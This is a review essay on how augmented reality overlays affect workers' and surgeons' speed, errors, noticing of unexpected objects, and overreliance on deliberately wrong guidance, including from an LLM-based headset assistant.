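Belsito, Franciosi and Di Pasquale (2024), in *The Impact of Augmented Reality Devices on Operator Performance in Manufacturing Contexts*, reviewed 55 studies published between 2011 and 2021. They found fewer errors with every type of AR device, but headsets made people slower, while projectors, monitors, tablets and phones made them faster. They counted how many studies found a significant improvement, a significant decline or neither, rather than averaging the effects, so a small study that missed a real effect counts as evidence of no difference. Still, their results suggest that Kaufmann's average effect on time could be small because it combines slower work with headsets and faster work with other devices.

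Headsets cause delays unrelated to where the guidance appears. In the Lego experiment, people sometimes had to press the "next" button repeatedly because it relied on finger tracking that was sensitive to lighting and skin colour. *Effectiveness of machining equipment user guides* (2025) compared paper, video and AR and found AR the most efficient, but some users struggled to focus on the display or to read it under the workshop lighting. Such problems put only the AR group at a disadvantage when the comparison group uses paper, but they are at least partly shared when every group wears the headset, as in the Lego and Duplo experiments.

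The choice of comparison can also make AR look better than it is. In the machining study, paper did worst on most measures, but people found video more user-friendly than AR. Without video, the study would have overstated AR's benefits. Gürerk and colleagues cite an experiment by Seeliger, Netland and Feuerriegel in which eight operators set up a machine with a HoloLens 2 or a tablet. Times and errors were similar, and the operators rated the tablet better for workload. *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality* (2026) found no overall advantage for AR in mental load or usability over a well-designed conventional system.

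In some experiments, the AR group gets more than a different display. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) compared an AR method with paper instructions for tightening bolts. With AR, the average time fell from 623 to 339 seconds and workload from 7.0 to 5.1 out of 20. Twenty-three people, about two-thirds of the participants, made a mistake with paper, and nobody did with AR. But the AR method also included a wrench connected to the system, so the result doesn't show how much the graphics contributed. A plant that bought the headsets but kept its old wrenches might see much smaller gains.

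The effect of guidance also depends on what the person has to work out. In the Duplo task, overlays removed the need to mentally rotate a picture and match it to the model. Among the students without overlays, those who did better on a test of mental rotation made fewer first-time errors, though the relationship was weak. The robot-programming study likewise found that any benefits of AR depended on the user, and that AR seemed to compensate for differences between people more than to help everyone. In the windshield repair, by contrast, an apprentice can already see where the damage is, and a graphic pointing to it would not tell him how long to polish.

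Easy tasks can hide differences between forms of guidance. Khalil and colleagues suspect that this happened with their truck, since people hardly used the help function. The screen group made so few errors on the Lego car that another form of guidance could hardly have reduced them.

Workload results are just as mixed. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) reports an experiment in which people assembled instruments during a simulated knee replacement, once with a paper manual and once with an AR headset. With AR they were faster and reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Each part of the operation involved 25 to 30 components and took 15 to 40 minutes, so AR could save them a good deal of searching and remembering. The Lego experiment found no reduction in workload, perhaps because its control group already had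 the instructions in view.

Ratings of effort also depend on how people judge themselves afterwards. *Comparing Paper- and AR-Based Assembly Manuals in Task Performance* (2026) adds a physical measure, recording blood-flow changes in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in working memory, alongside performance and perceived workload. It compares a paper manual with AR manuals fixed either to the user or to the room. Including both AR manuals makes it possible to separate the effect of wearing a headset from the effect of where the panel sits.

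### What correct guidance cannot test

Suppose a share $w$ of the instructions are wrong. Let $s$ be the chance that the technician makes a slip on a correct instruction, and $a$ the chance that she acts on a wrong one. If she does the right thing whenever she rejects a wrong instruction, the share of steps that go wrong is

$$E = (1-w)s + wa$$

When $w$ is zero, $E$ equals $s$ and $a$ has no effect. A technician who obeys everything and one who would catch every bad instruction get the same error score. The careful one will probably finish later, because she spends time checking instructions that are all correct, so she will rank lower in an experiment that also measures speed. If she ever rejects a correct instruction, her error score will be worse too.

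The experiments are still informative about $s$, and sometimes that is enough to settle which display leads to fewer errors. An overlay and a manual produce equally many when

$$a_{\text{overlay}} - a_{\text{manual}} = \frac{(1-w)(s_{\text{manual}} - s_{\text{overlay}})}{w}$$

In the Guided Reality test, 4% of the written instructions were wrong. If $w$ is 4% and all the errors in Tang's experiment are counted, the right-hand side is about 3.3. The left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the overlay would keep its advantage even if its users followed every wrong instruction and the manual's users followed none. If only first-time errors are counted, the right-hand side is about 0.32. In a job where errors don't spread, the overlay would therefore lose its advantage if its users were about 32 percentage points more likely than the manual's users to act on a wrong instruction. The Duplo data don't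 show whether the difference would be that large.

Even this comparison weights all errors equally, though opening a pressurised joint is far worse than picking up the wrong spanner. An overlay could halve the number of errors and still increase the harm if most of the errors it prevents are minor slips and most of those it adds come from people following dangerous instructions.

The fact that the Lego builders stopped looking back at the screen doesn't show that they relied on the guidance too much. The screen belonged to the same system as the overlay, so looking at it let them check their own work but not independently check the guidance. Checking an instruction is also wasted effort if the instructions are never wrong. A builder who stops checking because the guidance has been right for 60 steps is responding sensibly to what she has seen, and the experiment ends without giving her a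 wrong instruction.

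## Experiments on what people fail to notice

A technician following an overlay that circles each flange bolt could do every step correctly and still miss water beading on the next pipe. Researchers measure such misses by putting something in view without mentioning it and asking people afterwards whether they saw it. Much of the evidence on overlays comes from studies of pilots and surgeons.

### Pilots and head-up displays

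A head-up display shows flight information on a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can read it without looking down at the instruments. Fischer, Haines and Price addressed the cognitive issues this raises in a 1980 NASA paper. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs found in pooled results that head-up displays improved performance on most tasks but worsened it for entirely unexpected events.

Head-worn displays seem to produce the same trade-off. Hults and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Alexander (2009) in which pilots with such displays kept closer to the intended flight path but were more likely to miss unexpected critical events. Hults and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers with an AR head-up display were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road.

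A single detection score can hide a display's effect on whether pilots notice an unexpected event. Suppose a simulated flight contains 50 routine events and one aircraft parked on the runway. If a display helps each pilot catch two more routine events but makes half of the pilots miss the aircraft, the average score still rises.

Laboratory experiments suggest one reason for the split. When people track black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones, they notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. When they track the white shapes, the pattern reverses. People are better at noticing unexpected objects that resemble what they are looking for. They can still miss objects that stand out, and in one such experiment about 30% of people missed a red cross. A technician who is looking for bright graphics on a grey pump might therefore be especially likely to miss a grey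 drip, although this is a large extrapolation from experiments with moving shapes.

### Four surgical experiments

Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, tested whether overlays also make surgeons miss things. Ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target inside a model cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera picture, and 15 saw the same picture with outlines of hidden structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The scene also contained a stray screw and a critical complication, an optic nerve that hung into the sinus. The overlay group navigated more accurately, but only one noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 with the plain view. Nobody in the overlay group noticed the displaced optic nerve, even though the overlay outlined optic nerves.

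The plain-view group had no guidance, so this experiment can't show whether the harm came from the overlay or from having guidance. Dixon and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2014 with 50 surgeons and residents and the same two surprises. Half saw the navigation information on the endoscope picture and half on a second monitor. Fifteen of the 25 with the second monitor noticed the screw, compared with eight of the 25 with the overlay. Almost nobody in either group noticed the complication. The overlay group navigated no better this time, perhaps because both groups had the same information.

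Marcus and colleagues asked 50 medical students and junior doctors, none of them experienced with endoscopes, to find a bulging artery in a model head. Ten had no guidance, and ten had three views of the brain on a separate screen. The other 30 had one of three overlays: a solid model, a wire mesh, or a partly transparent view that appeared on demand. Every kind of guidance made people faster and more precise, but people with guidance were less likely to notice an unexpected surgical clip. Nine of the ten without guidance noticed it, compared with four of the ten who used the separate screen and two to four of the ten with each overlay.

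In *The Image-Enhanced Operating Environment in Robot Assisted Laparoscopic Partial Nephrectomy*, Hughes-Hallett (2015) asked whether people miss things because of the guidance itself or because of the mental load of using it. Seventy-three surgeons and residents watched a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. Thirty-nine had to count the movements of two instruments, and the other 34 only had to watch. A swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle.

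| Experiment and object | Noticed without guidance | Noticed with guidance on a separate display | Noticed with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon 2013, either object | 12 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon 2013, screw | 7 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon 2013, complication | 7 of 17 | – | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon 2014, screw | – | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon 2014, complication | – | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus, clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
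| Hughes-Hallett, swab | 7 of 24 | – | 12 of 49 |
| Hughes-Hallett, suture | 22 of 24 | – | 44 of 49 |

In the Hughes-Hallett experiment, the overlays made little difference to what people noticed, but counting made people much less likely to notice the swab. Three of the 39 people who counted noticed it, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. About 90% of both groups saw the suture. The counting task seems to have drawn attention towards the middle of the picture and away from its edge.

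### How uncertain the results are

These groups are small, and each person's result is only a yes or a no. The differences between groups given below come from the published counts. Each has a range, calculated with Newcombe's method, a standard way of comparing two proportions, that shows which true differences are reasonably compatible with the result.

| Comparison | Gap in noticing (percentage points) | 95% range |
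|---|---|---|
| Dixon 2013, either object: plain view minus overlay | 64 | 31 to 81 |
| Dixon 2014, screw: second monitor minus overlay | 28 | 0.5 to 50 |
| Marcus, clip: no guidance minus separate screen | 50 | 8 to 75 |
| Marcus, clip: separate screen minus overlays | 7 | −23 to 39 |
| Hughes-Hallett, swab: no overlay minus overlays | 5 | −15 to 27 |
| Hughes-Hallett, swab: watching minus counting | 39 | 19 to 56 |

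The 2013 experiment leaves little doubt that people with the overlay noticed less than people with the plain view. The 2014 result is borderline. Its range barely excludes zero, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 9% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if the displays were equally good.

Marcus and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of display, but only ten people used the separate screen, so the study could easily have missed one. Their results are compatible with an overlay disadvantage larger than the 28 points in the 2014 experiment, and also with an overlay advantage of 23 points, so they don't contradict the 2014 result.

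The Hughes-Hallett experiment could also detect only limited harm from an overlay. Only 29% of people noticed the swab without an overlay, so an overlay could not have reduced noticing by more than 29 percentage points. Almost everyone saw the suture, so an overlay could hardly have increased the number who noticed it.

### Two surprises and four questions

Hults and colleagues accept that surgeons in these experiments missed important things. Their doubt is whether the misses count as inattentional blindness.

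Both Dixon experiments and the Hughes-Hallett experiment showed two surprises at once, and none reported which one people noticed first. Spotting one could have prompted people to look for the other. Showing two surprises also gives people two chances to notice something. If half the participants would notice each surprise if it were shown alone, and noticing one didn't affect noticing the other, 75% would notice at least one.

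The counts from 2013 allow a partial check on this criticism. Seven people with the plain view noticed the screw, seven noticed the complication, and 12 noticed at least one, so two noticed both. If noticing one object had no effect on noticing the other, about three people would be expected to notice both. This gives no sign that spotting one object led people to the other, although the numbers are too small to rule it out.

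Having a second object to notice raised the detection rate. The often-quoted figure of 12 out of 17 is about 71%, but the rate for each object on its own was only 41%. Counting only the screw narrows the gap between the displays from 64 percentage points to 35, with a range of 4 to 58, so the overlay still looks harmful, but less so.

Scoring is a more serious problem. Dixon and colleagues asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether people had noticed anything unusual to whether they had noticed a screw. They reported the answers but did not say which question was their main measure. In 2013, four of the 32 participants reported something unusual in answer to the open question. In 2014, seven of the 25 people with the second monitor did so, compared with four of the 25 with the overlay, a gap of 12 percentage points and less than half the gap for the screw.

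The open question is closer to real work, because nobody will ask the technician whether she has seen a leak. On that question, most people failed with either display. But a person could notice a screw in a model cadaver and not think it unusual, so the question probably undercounts those who saw it. A question that names the screw can overcount them, because an unsure person may be tempted to say yes. Both questions also depend on memory, and someone may have seen an object and forgotten it by the end of the task.

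The Marcus experiment avoids the problem of multiple surprises because its only surprise was a clip. Hults and colleagues still object that its researchers reported prompting participants but didn't explain how they decided who had noticed. A novice might also see the clip without realizing that it doesn't belong there, but that can't explain much of the result, since nine of the ten novices without guidance reported the clip.

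If a technician misses a leak, the room floods whether she was inattentionally blind or was dividing her attention badly. For a plant manager, the distinction mainly affects the choice of remedy.

Experience does not reliably keep people from missing things. The surgical experiments found no clear difference between senior and junior staff, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Yet when medical students and anaesthesiologists watched a video of an operation, 38 of the 46 students noticed the patient's head move, compared with only 13 of the 31 anaesthesiologists. The researchers suggest that students may filter out less of what they see.

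### Overlay, guidance or load

If overlays themselves cause people to miss things, people should miss more with an overlay than with the same guidance on a separate screen, and the separate screen should do little harm. If any guidance causes the misses, the overlay and the separate screen should be about equally bad, and both worse than no guidance. If workload causes them, the display should matter only when it changes how demanding the task is.

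Only Marcus and colleagues compared no guidance, a separate screen and overlays, all of which are needed to test the first two explanations. The separate screen was associated with a 50-point drop in noticing, and the overlays with a slightly larger one. This favours the explanation that any guidance reduces noticing. The 2014 experiment, which had no group without guidance, favours the explanation that an overlay reduces it further than a separate screen does. Combining the two experiments' overlay-versus-screen results, weighted by sample size, puts noticing about 20 points lower with an overlay, with a range from 1 point higher to 41 points lower. This is a rough estimate, because the people, tasks and hidden objects all differed.

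Load has the clearest support from a single experiment, but it explains the other experiments less easily. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues argue that guidance in the Dixon experiments added work, because people had to keep a tracked probe and a reference marker in a camera's line of sight. Their own participants only watched a video and had no equipment to manage, which could be why the overlay did no harm.

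The workload ratings in Hughes-Hallett's review cast doubt on heavy workload as the reason people with guidance notice less. In a 2011 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 12 people performed a simulated skull operation with and without guidance. With guidance, their average ratings fell from 8.0 to 4.6 for mental demand and from 9.1 to 3.7 for effort. Another experiment, with experts, found no significant difference. However, a general rating could miss brief moments when operating the system took all of someone's attention.

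The Hughes-Hallett experiment also exaggerates the effect of ordinary changes in load. People in the low-load group only had to watch, so they could look around the picture freely, whereas a technician replacing a pump is always doing something, even when the instruction is easy.

The anatomy overlay in the video may also have been harmless because people didn't need it to count instrument movements and didn't have to act on it. Someone who relies on a ring to know which bolt to undo has much more reason to keep looking at the ring.

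Another possible explanation is that guidance reduces noticing by letting people finish sooner. In the Marcus experiment, every kind of guidance shortened the task, so people with guidance had less time to spot the clip. They may also have taken a more direct route and seen less of the surroundings. In the Hughes-Hallett experiment, everyone watched the same video for the same length of time, and the overlay made no clear difference. If time is the main cause, a short pause to look around might partly offset the effect. The published counts can't separate this explanation from the others.

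People also miss things when they have no overlays or guidance. When 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, 20 missed an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. In another study, 108 of 142 people watching a simulated resuscitation did not notice that the patient's oxygen supply had become disconnected. Taking away the technician's headset would therefore not prevent all missed leaks.

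This is why we can learn little about overlays from an experiment without a comparison group. In *Enhanced Surgeons* (Davis, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), 12 volunteers, mostly biomedical engineering students, used a surgical tool to remove a marble from a printed liver inside a plastic torso. They did the task three times while watching a monitor with an overlay on it. Only one noticed a black plastic spider in the scene. The study was designed to compare overlays, so nobody did the task without one. The volunteers were also learning to use an awkward tool while watching a screen, which might have been distracting enough on its own to make them miss the spider.

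The method could still be useful for a larger study, because surgeons are hard to recruit and students can do this task. Davis and colleagues chose a spider as the unexpected object because non-experts didn't always recognize a surgical clip as out of place. If 60% of people would notice an object with guidance on a separate screen and 40% with an overlay, a study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The object would also have to be easier to see than the spider, since a display can't reduce noticing much when almost nobody notices anyway.

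Hults and colleagues ran the search for their review in October 2022. Qu and colleagues (2026) have since compared see-through glasses with a phone map, but their study differed from the surgical experiments because participants could start to expect the researchers' questions about the room.

### Putting guidance beside the view

One proposed solution is to show the guidance next to the work instead of on top of it. Birlo, Edwards and colleagues (2022) reviewed 91 articles on see-through headsets in *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*. They warned that even an accurate overlay could distract surgeons or obstruct their view, and slow their response to bleeding. They cited a proposal to place a model of the anatomy nearby, turned to match the patient's orientation but not overlaid on the body.

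*Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019) reports a randomized test of this arrangement. Thirty-six experienced surgeons removed a gallbladder on a simulator, then repeated the operation three times with an overlay, an unaligned picture beside the view, or no guidance. Because the operation was simulated, the researchers could align the overlay perfectly, which is impossible in a patient. Misalignment therefore can't explain any harm the overlay did.

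Both kinds of guidance reduced perforations and serious complications, but the picture beside the surgeon's view reduced them more than the overlay did. Surgeons who used the side-by-side picture also made fewer and shorter instrument movements than either of the other groups. The overlay group took longer than the other two groups on the delicate dissection around the gallbladder's duct and artery, and found their guidance more distracting than the side-by-side group did.

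This is good evidence for the proposal as a way to reduce surgical errors. But the measures were simulator scores and workload, so it doesn't show that the surgeons would have noticed a stray swab. The evidence on noticing is weaker, because although the 2014 Dixon experiment favours a second monitor, the separate screen in the Marcus experiment caused most of the drop in noticing that an overlay did. Letting people call up the overlay on demand didn't obviously help either, since four out of ten noticed the clip, the same number as with the always-on wire mesh.

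Moving the guidance aside also loses some of an overlay's benefits. The Duplo builders who worked from a picture on a panel made far more mistakes than those who saw each brick displayed where it belonged. A surgeon who already works from a screen can glance at another picture beside it, but a technician with a tablet on her toolbox has to turn her head and then find the right bolt again. A headset panel just to the side of the flange might be her closest equivalent to the surgeon's second picture.

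An overlay is most useful when it shows something the person can't otherwise see. In a survey in Hughes-Hallett's thesis, 38 of 63 surgeons thought an overlay would help them cut out a tumour hidden entirely inside the kidney, but only 11 thought so for a tumour that bulges from the surface. The response rate was 29%, and surgeons who already liked the technology may have been more likely to respond, but that alone would not explain why more of them favoured the overlay for the hidden tumour.

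Similarly, in the pump job, an overlay could show where a pipe runs behind a wall, which would be hard to work out from a tablet. But the flange bolts are in plain view, so once the technician has found the right flange, a ring around each bolt adds little information and may still make her somewhat less aware of the pipes nearby. A panel beside the flange would reduce that clutter but would not give her any reason to look for a leak. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by someone with a different goal, whose task would include looking for what the first person did not expect.

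## Experiments in which the guidance is wrong

The guidance in the surgical experiments was accurate, but it did not mention a danger. Fewer researchers have given people a wrong instruction during hands-on work and counted how many followed it. The errors have to be hidden, because participants who expect them will look for them, and no ethics committee would let researchers trick someone into a dangerous action such as opening a pressurised pipe. The evidence therefore comes from tasks with coloured water, coffee machines and playing cards, where mistakes do participants little harm.

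### Three wrong steps on a mixing rig

The experiment most like the pump job is in a master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026). Rejc asked 18 people to mix liquids on a laboratory rig that imitates an industrial machine, with vessels, sensors and pumps. They wore a HoloLens 2, which showed a chat window and a PDF manual as panels and drew wireframe cubes around the parts to use. When they asked for help aloud, an assistant built on an OpenAI language model answered in text and speech.

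Everyone did the same three tasks in the same order. In the first task, the assistant was wrong on three of the 16 substeps. It was correct in the other two tasks, and the manual was correct throughout. The headset showed the relevant manual page next to the chat window, so comparing the two took little effort.

People could notice the planted errors in different ways. One instruction was to fill the smaller vessel with red water, and then to fill the smaller vessel with only water. The second "smaller" should have been "larger", so the instruction contradicted itself. Another was to put the sensors into the vessels and then place the lid on top, but anyone holding the lid could see that the sensors go through ports in it. The last gave the switch for pump 3 instead of pump 4. The number 3 doesn't look wrong, so a person would have to read the manual, trace the connections or notice that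 the wrong pump was running.

Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction. The 18 people followed an average of 1.17 of the three wrong instructions each, or 21 of 54 in total (39%). Because the sample is small, the share of similar people who would follow at least one could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%.

The share of people who followed a wrong instruction fell from 44% at the first opportunity to 33% at the last, a difference of only two people. This does not suggest that people are more likely to follow a wrong pump number than a self-contradictory sentence, but the pump error came last, when some participants already had reason to be suspicious.

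The rate of following wrong instructions varied more between participants than between instructions. Seven participants followed none of the three wrong instructions, and four followed all three. If everyone had been equally likely to follow each one, only about one person would have followed all three. This suggests that some people were consistently more inclined to follow the assistant, or less able to tell when it was wrong.

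| | Followed at least one wrong instruction (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI before the first task (out of 5) | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Trust in the AI after the first task | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Substeps correct, first task | 69.3% | 94.2% |
| Substeps correct, second task | 88.9% | 96.0% |
| Substeps correct, third task | 77.0% | 87.5% |
| Time looking at the manual, first task | 333 s | 289 s |
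| Time looking at the chat window, first task | 365 s | 291 s |
| Workload, first task (out of 20) | 8.5 | 8.1 |

### Did trust lead people to follow the errors?

Rejc concludes that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its errors. Trust and the number of errors followed had a correlation of 0.59, and in a simple regression each extra point of trust was associated with about 2.2 times as many followed errors. But the trust scores in this analysis come from a questionnaire people filled in after the first task, when those who had caught the assistant in a mistake had more reason to rate it low than those who had noticed nothing.

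The scores fit that explanation well. The two groups differed by only 0.16 points before the task and by 0.75 points after it. Errors that people didn't notice may have left their trust unchanged. Rejc accepts that detecting errors probably lowered trust, but chose the later score as the predictor because it reflects people's opinion after they had seen the assistant's answers. For the same reason, the later score is unsuitable for showing that trust came first.

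Trust measured before the task would be a fairer predictor. However, answers to the six questions were not very consistent with each other in that first round, so a weak result would be inconclusive. Trust fell more steeply among people who followed no errors, but this could also be chance, since the difference between the two groups' changes in trust was not statistically significant. The raw data are public, so other researchers can test the alternatives.

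A second questionnaire asked about trust in language models in general. Those scores barely changed during the session and were not clearly related to whether participants followed wrong instructions. General scepticism may offer little protection when the instructions appear in a headset. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were sceptical of language models but did not extend this to the instructions they saw in the headset.

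### Performance and looking at the manual

Rejc also reports that people who followed more wrong instructions performed worse, with a correlation of −0.76. This is partly a result of how performance was scored. The score is the share of substeps done correctly, so if following a wrong instruction makes that substep incorrect, each one lowers the score by 6.25 percentage points. The 11 people who followed planted errors averaged 1.9 each, which would lower their scores by about 12 points, or about half of the 25 points by which they trailed the other group.

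Apart from the planted errors, these 11 people got about three substeps wrong each in the first task, and the other seven got about one wrong. One mistake on the rig could have caused another, but the same people also did worse in the second and third tasks, by about 1.3 and 1.7 substeps, when all the instructions were correct. They may have been less careful or found the rig harder to understand, and either could also have made them worse at spotting a wrong instruction.

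About two-thirds of the incorrect substeps in the first task did not come from following a planted error. Checking only for overreliance would miss most of the mistakes in a session like this one, even though the assistant was wrong nearly a fifth of the time.

The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret than the thesis suggests. Rejc treats time looking at the manual as checking and time looking at the chat window as reliance. Across the three tasks combined, people with more trust looked somewhat more at the chat window and less at the manual. But that analysis counts each person three times, and the pattern was clearest in the third task, which had no errors to catch. In the task with the planted errors, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

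Time spent looking at the manual also had no clear relationship with overreliance. Its correlation with the number of errors followed was −0.10, and the group that followed errors looked at the manual for longer on average. With 18 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show that reading the manual is useless, but it provides no direct evidence that people followed errors because they looked at the manual too little.

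Total looking time may be the wrong measure, because a person can look at the manual for a minute either to compare a pump number or because she is lost. The thesis counts people as overrelying even if they checked the manual and followed the wrong instruction anyway. A more useful measure would be whether someone looked at the relevant line between receiving a wrong instruction and acting on it.

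A larger study of people working at a computer also suggests that how people check the guidance matters. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently once they had verified an answer, while those who relied on it more kept going back to its responses.

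The people on the mixing rig who followed none of the wrong instructions did not report a higher workload than the others. If they avoided the errors by checking, this apparently didn't feel like much extra work, perhaps because the manual was already in view. Checking would be more burdensome for a technician whose isolation plan is in an office down the corridor.

### What the mixing experiment can be compared with

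To estimate how the errors affected trust, Rejc compared these 18 people with 18 others who had used the same assistant without planted errors. The comparison group had taken part a few months earlier in an experiment by Madritsch and colleagues, who developed the headset system. After the first task, average trust was 2.63 with the errors and 3.51 without them.

Nearly half of that difference existed before anyone started, when the averages were 3.08 and 3.48. Trust then fell by 0.45 points in the group that received wrong instructions and hardly changed in the other group. The errors probably lowered trust, but by about half the difference in final scores. One group also filled in its questionnaires on paper and the other digitally.

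Trust did not recover during the next two tasks, although the assistant made no more mistakes. The seven people who had followed none of its errors rated their trust in it at 2.17 after both the first task and the third. A bad start can evidently make people wary for the rest of a session. In practice, a system is more likely to start with a long run of correct answers, which this experiment did not test.

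Madritsch and colleagues also had a group who used the headset with only the manual, so their experiment compares having an assistant with not having one. Both groups saw their instructions in the headset. Neither experiment compared an overlay with a panel or a tablet. A short paper based on the planted-error experiment, accepted for the 2026 ACM Conference on Conversational User Interfaces, uses the same 18 people, so it adds no independent evidence.

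### An X-ray view and a map

In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) compared two displays. Thirty-two people wearing Apple Vision Pro headsets stood at various points in a real two-floor building. They had 20 seconds to choose which of four virtual coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest, and earned a small bonus each time they chose the best one.

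The right answer depended on walking distance and the length of the queue. The researchers told participants to assume a walking speed of one metre per second and a wait of 15 seconds per person. A machine 40 metres away with one person waiting would take 55 seconds, and one 20 metres away with three people waiting would take 65 seconds.

The X-ray view used a life-size model of the building to show people the machines through the walls, with human figures standing in the queues. It is an overlay because each machine appeared in the direction where it would really be. The minimap showed the same information on a flat plan in a headset panel. Everyone used both displays, with and without suggestions from a simulated AI, and made eight choices in each of the four combinations.

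The researchers describe the AI as 75% accurate, but that figure includes half credit for middling choices. In every eight suggestions, the AI failed to pick the best machine three times, choosing a middling one twice and the worst one once. Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was or whether their own choices had been right.

| | X-ray view | Minimap |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.88 |
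| Median score with AI | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, per 8 choices | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Suggestions rejected for a worse option, per 8 choices | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Average time without AI | 13.8 s | 11.8 s |
| Average time with AI | 13.0 s | 12.1 s |
| Median rate of errors when pointing to the chosen machine | 0% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues found that people accepted nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions with the X-ray view, compared with about a quarter with the minimap. People were also slower with the X-ray view, though they felt equally confident with both displays. The researchers had expected the X-ray view to help people judge the suggestions, because they would not have to translate a map into the space around them.

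The X-ray view did have one clear advantage. When people pointed to where they thought the machine was after choosing, they made fewer mistakes if they had used the X-ray view. An overlay might likewise help a technician find a valve but make them worse at judging whether it is the right one to close.

### Why people accepted more wrong suggestions

In interviews, participants said the figures in a queue overlapped in the X-ray view, which made them hard to count. A machine just behind a wall looked close even when the route was long, and people had to turn around to find machines outside their view. Participants said the AI's suggestion gave them a shortcut, and some found it more convincing because it appeared as part of the building.

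The two displays also seem to have affected when people consulted the AI. With the minimap, 22 of the 32 said they made their own choice first and then consulted it. With the X-ray view, people often used the AI's suggestion as a starting point. Starting from the suggestion could plausibly lead to overreliance, but the evidence for this difference is what people remembered and reported after about half an hour of choices.

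Much of the problem seems to have been the difficulty of the X-ray view itself, since people did far worse with it than with the minimap even without AI. With AI, they accepted roughly twice as many wrong suggestions as with the minimap, but they also rejected roughly twice as many suggestions in favour of something worse. If the X-ray view had only made people more willing to follow the AI, the second kind of error should have fallen.

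Some of the apparent overreliance must be coincidence. A person who ignored the AI entirely would still sometimes choose the same bad machine that it had suggested. Let $o$ be her chance of choosing the best machine on her own. With two middling suggestions and one worst suggestion in every eight, she would match an average of

$$1 - o$$

of them by accident. If the median scores without AI stand in for averages, this gives between 0.34 and 0.68 accidental matches with the X-ray view, and between 0.12 and 0.24 with the minimap. The ranges depend on how many bad choices were middling and how many were the worst. Coincidence could therefore explain between about 0.10 and 0.56 of the 0.69 difference in wrong suggestions accepted, but probably not all of it.

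The AI influenced people using the X-ray view. Their median score was 0.20 higher than without AI when its suggestion was right, and 0.16 lower when it was wrong. With the minimap, neither difference was statistically significant.

Participants had some reason to rely on the AI more with the X-ray view, even though they were poor at identifying the suggestions they should reject. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 0.75, which is better than the typical score with the X-ray view, with or without AI. With the minimap, the typical score was 0.88, so accepting every suggestion would have lowered it.

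Liu and colleagues suggest that the X-ray view may also have reduced how hard people thought about the choice. Decisions with AI took 11.2 seconds with the X-ray view, after the researchers subtracted the time people spent finding the first two machines, and 12.1 seconds with the minimap. They couldn't make the same subtraction for the minimap because first-person video didn't show when someone had found the machines on the map. They also acknowledge that people may have started to evaluate one machine while looking for the next. The difference of less than a second is therefore weak evidence that people thought less.

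The experiment can't isolate the effect of an overlay, because these displays also differed in other ways. The X-ray view was life-size, showed the building from where the person stood and required more head turning, while the minimap gave an overview of everything at once. The X-ray view is more like an overlay that shows a pipe behind a wall than a ring around a visible flange bolt. The ring has none of the queue-counting or distance problems.

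Both displays were in the same headset, so the results do not show how an overlay compares with a tablet. People only had to name a machine. They held no tools and did not have to walk to the machine, where they would have seen a long queue if the suggestion was bad.

### False labels and contradictory instructions

People do better when they have recently seen the truth for themselves. In *The Impact of Manipulative Content on Human Performance in Augmented Reality*, Anspach (2025) had people wearing a HoloLens 2 headset play Concentration with 16 real cards. In this memory game, players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs. Once a player had turned over a card, a label appeared beside it and stayed for the rest of the round.

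The labels were correct in one round, false in another and irrelevant in a third, where they gave facts about platypuses. One round mixed all three kinds, and one had no labels. Nineteen people took part, but technical faults spoiled two sessions and Anspach excluded one person as an outlier, leaving 16.

Players needed an average of 13.4 turns to clear the cards with correct labels, 17.3 without labels and 19.3 with false labels. Anspach concludes that false labels harmed performance. False labels were clearly worse than correct ones, but the difference between false labels and no labels was not statistically significant. With only 16 players, the experiment could easily have missed a modest harm.

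The irrelevant labels had a clearer cost. Players took an average of 134 seconds with the platypus facts and 91 seconds with no labels.

Some players quickly recognized the false labels and ignored them. Others used them to mark which cards they had already turned over. But some confused the false labels with the cards they had memorized, and some kept calling the labels hints even when they were obviously wrong or unrelated to the game. The players had seen each card before its label appeared and could turn it over again to check. The technician usually hasn't seen the inside of a pipe before the assistant tells her it is empty.

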